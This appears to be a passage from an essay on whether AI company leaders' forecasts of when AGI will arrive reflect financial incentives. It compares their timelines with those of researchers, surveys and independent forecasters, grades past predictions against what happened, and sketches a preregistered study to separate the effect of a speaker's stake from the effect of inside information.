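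Some slippage is normal even for an honest forecaster. Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone is sure AGI will arrive within five years and thinks every date in that period is equally likely. Their average date is the middle of 2028. If a year passes without AGI, only four years remain and the average becomes the start of 2029. The date has slipped by six months in a year, a slope of 0.5, though the forecaster has learned only that AGI has not arrived yet. If the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, as in the fusion example, an honest forecaster's slope is 1. Amodei's slope of 0.6 is therefore no sign of dishonesty.

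In 2011, when DeepMind was a young start-up that needed investors, Shane Legg estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He gave the same estimate to Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023, when Google had owned the company for almost ten years. His financial position had changed completely, so fundraising is a poor explanation for the date. However, an unchanged estimate doesn't prove good judgment, since a forecaster who ignored all new evidence would also keep the same date.

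Outsiders' forecasts have moved much further, and in the opposite direction. Sarma and colleagues report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI around 2070 when asked in 2020, and around 2033 by early 2026, though Metaculus uses an easier definition than many others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a professional forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

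Many outsiders have moved closer to the view of executives who kept saying "a few years." The evidence may have convinced these outsiders, or the executives may have influenced them. Fast AI progress makes the first explanation more likely, but a graph of forecast dates isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### What leaders believed before they had companies

The financial incentive cannot explain what a leader said before having a company to promote. Amodei's record goes back to October 2013, when he and two other outsiders met the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, to discuss its strategy. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford (MIRI, 2014).

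Alexander cites this debate as evidence that AI leaders were worried long before they could profit from saying so. Amodei did take the subject seriously, but in MIRI's transcript he also questioned its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, about whether AI was as dangerous as Yudkowsky thought. Amodei doubted that an AI built with methods like neural networks would necessarily be dangerous, and suggested that a system flawed enough to be unsafe might also be too flawed to work. His forecast in the debate was about machine vision, where he imagined that someone, probably Google, might match the human visual system "maybe within 10 or 20 years".

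By 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI. Alexander recounts that in July of that year Amodei told the podcast 80,000 Hours he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate. Amodei's 2026 essay on slowing down makes a similar proposal. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) summarises another discussion from that month, in which Amodei argued that the risk would be much higher if AGI came soon than if it took a long time. It might come soon, for example, if it needed only existing methods and a lot of scaling. He was considering an early date but did not predict one.

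These records are good evidence that Amodei's concern about danger is sincere. They are much weaker evidence about his timelines, because a person can fear AGI without expecting it soon. Yudkowsky, the most worried person at the 2013 meeting, talked about an AGI project "30 years from now that's about to destroy the world". Surveys of AI researchers also show fear of AI alongside long timelines. In 2024, more than half of the 1,580 researchers in a survey Alexander cites saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. A year earlier, AI researchers typically expected human-level AI to be more than 20 years away.

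That earlier survey is the one most often used for comparison with academics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected predictions from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When Grace's team asked about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. The wording of the question changed the answer by 69 years, over three times the gap between 2047 and Amodei's 2027.

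*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the vast majority of forecasts from a panel organised by the Forecasting Research Institute fell far short of lab leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The panel's experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. By spring 2026, the panel expected AI to have a greater impact than it had predicted nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

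Money may not explain the whole gap between executives' timelines and outsiders'. Inside information could also produce it, as could a tendency for people who already expect AGI soon to join AI companies. A better comparison would follow the same people over time. Suppose a researcher expected AGI in 2045, founded a company and now expects it in 2028, 17 years sooner. If similar researchers who stayed in universities moved from 2055 to 2045 over the same period, public news could account for ten of those 17 years. The founder's stake could explain at most the other seven, and inside information might explain some of those.

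Former staff offer a useful comparison because they know how a lab works but may no longer profit from its success. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. His timelines have been among the shortest of any independent forecaster's, and a wish to raise OpenAI's valuation cannot explain them. But he does have a reputation to protect, since he is best known for predicting that AI would advance very quickly.

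### Who has been right so far

Accuracy matters more to most listeners than motive. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

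The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Most people also expected AI to reach three hours on METR's 80%-reliability time horizon by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

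Outsiders were right about some things. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd also scored a period of unusually fast progress, which favours anyone who habitually predicts fast progress. The same leaders could look much worse over a slower period. Experts have not always been too cautious, either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored a 2016 survey of 352 experts and found that they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late.

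A biased speaker can still be closer to the truth than an impartial one who knows less. Suppose executives' forecasts are three years too early on average and vary around that average by two years. Outsiders are right on average, but individual forecasts vary by six years. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error by squaring them:

- Executive: √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 years
- Outsider: √(0² + 6²) = 6 years

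A listener who had to rely on one person should choose the executive. If the listener knew about the three-year bias, adding three years to the executive's date would reduce the typical error to two years. Averaging nine outsiders' dates would do just as well if their errors were independent, but the mathematics forecasts show that outsiders can share the same mistake.

Scores also depend on which forecasts the grader chooses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12, and only one of those five had come true. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so this record is a poor guide to executives' ordinary forecasts. Early dates also fail sooner. A prediction of AGI by 2025 has already been refuted, but a prediction that AGI will take until 2060 cannot fail until AGI arrives.

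Graders also disagree about what counts as a success. The Ledger marks Altman's forecast about AI agents joining the workforce as a miss, though he said only that they "may" join it. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code as false. It rejects the number of lines as a measure, because a simple script can produce any number of useless ones. A commenter replied that Amodei probably meant lines.

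The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. It described AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Their predictions, much like those of the company leaders, were too optimistic about the speed of progress.

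In November the group concluded that its newer, more cautious forecasts had put the dates too late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Amodei said in January that powerful AI was possibly one to two years away, so an independent group now gives roughly even odds to something close to what he described.

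The group's agreement is not completely independent evidence, because its most important source was METR's study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, but stressed that this was very uncertain. METR also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version leaves out the evidence for this. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment of data that came from a company with a stake in the findings.

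### A study that could settle more

A better study would begin with a complete set of statements, not a selection like the one Belsunces Gonçalves uses. Researchers could choose the speakers and sources in advance and collect every timeline claim in those sources, including unremarkable ones. The speakers should include academics, independent forecasters and former staff as well as executives.

For each statement, the researchers would record:

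- the exact words, the date and the definition of AGI
- whether the speaker gave an earliest possible date, a best guess or a date by which they felt sure
- the audience, and whether lawyers were likely to have reviewed the wording
- the speaker's stake at the time, including shares, current fundraising and pending legislation

Two people would code each statement separately, without knowing who had made it, so that their opinion of Altman or Amodei could not influence how they read an ambiguous phrase. The researchers could then estimate an equation such as

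years until AGI = speaker + month + s × stake + a × audience + error

The speaker term accounts for each person's usual optimism, and the month term accounts for news that everyone has seen. The number s measures how much a forecast changes when the same person gains or loses a stake, and the number a measures how much it changes with the audience. If s were −3, acquiring a stake would be associated with a predicted date three years earlier.

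The researchers should publish their plan before they analyse the data. With five kinds of audience, three time windows and four definitions of AGI, they could make 60 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of these would look significant even if interest had no effect. Publishing the plan first would prevent the researchers from choosing those three afterwards. The plan should also state what result would count against the incentive argument.

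People often gain a stake and inside information at the same time, so s would include the effects of both. People who leave a lab and sell their shares could help separate the two effects, because they lose the stake at once but keep much of what they know. If they started forecasting later dates soon after the sale, that would suggest the stake had influenced their earlier forecasts. Checking forecasts once the dates have passed would also help, since better information should make insiders' forecasts more accurate, while bias should make them consistently too early.

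Researchers could start collecting statements now, before several leaders' stakes change. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of theirs. Forecasts recorded before and after those events would be more informative than another search through old interviews.
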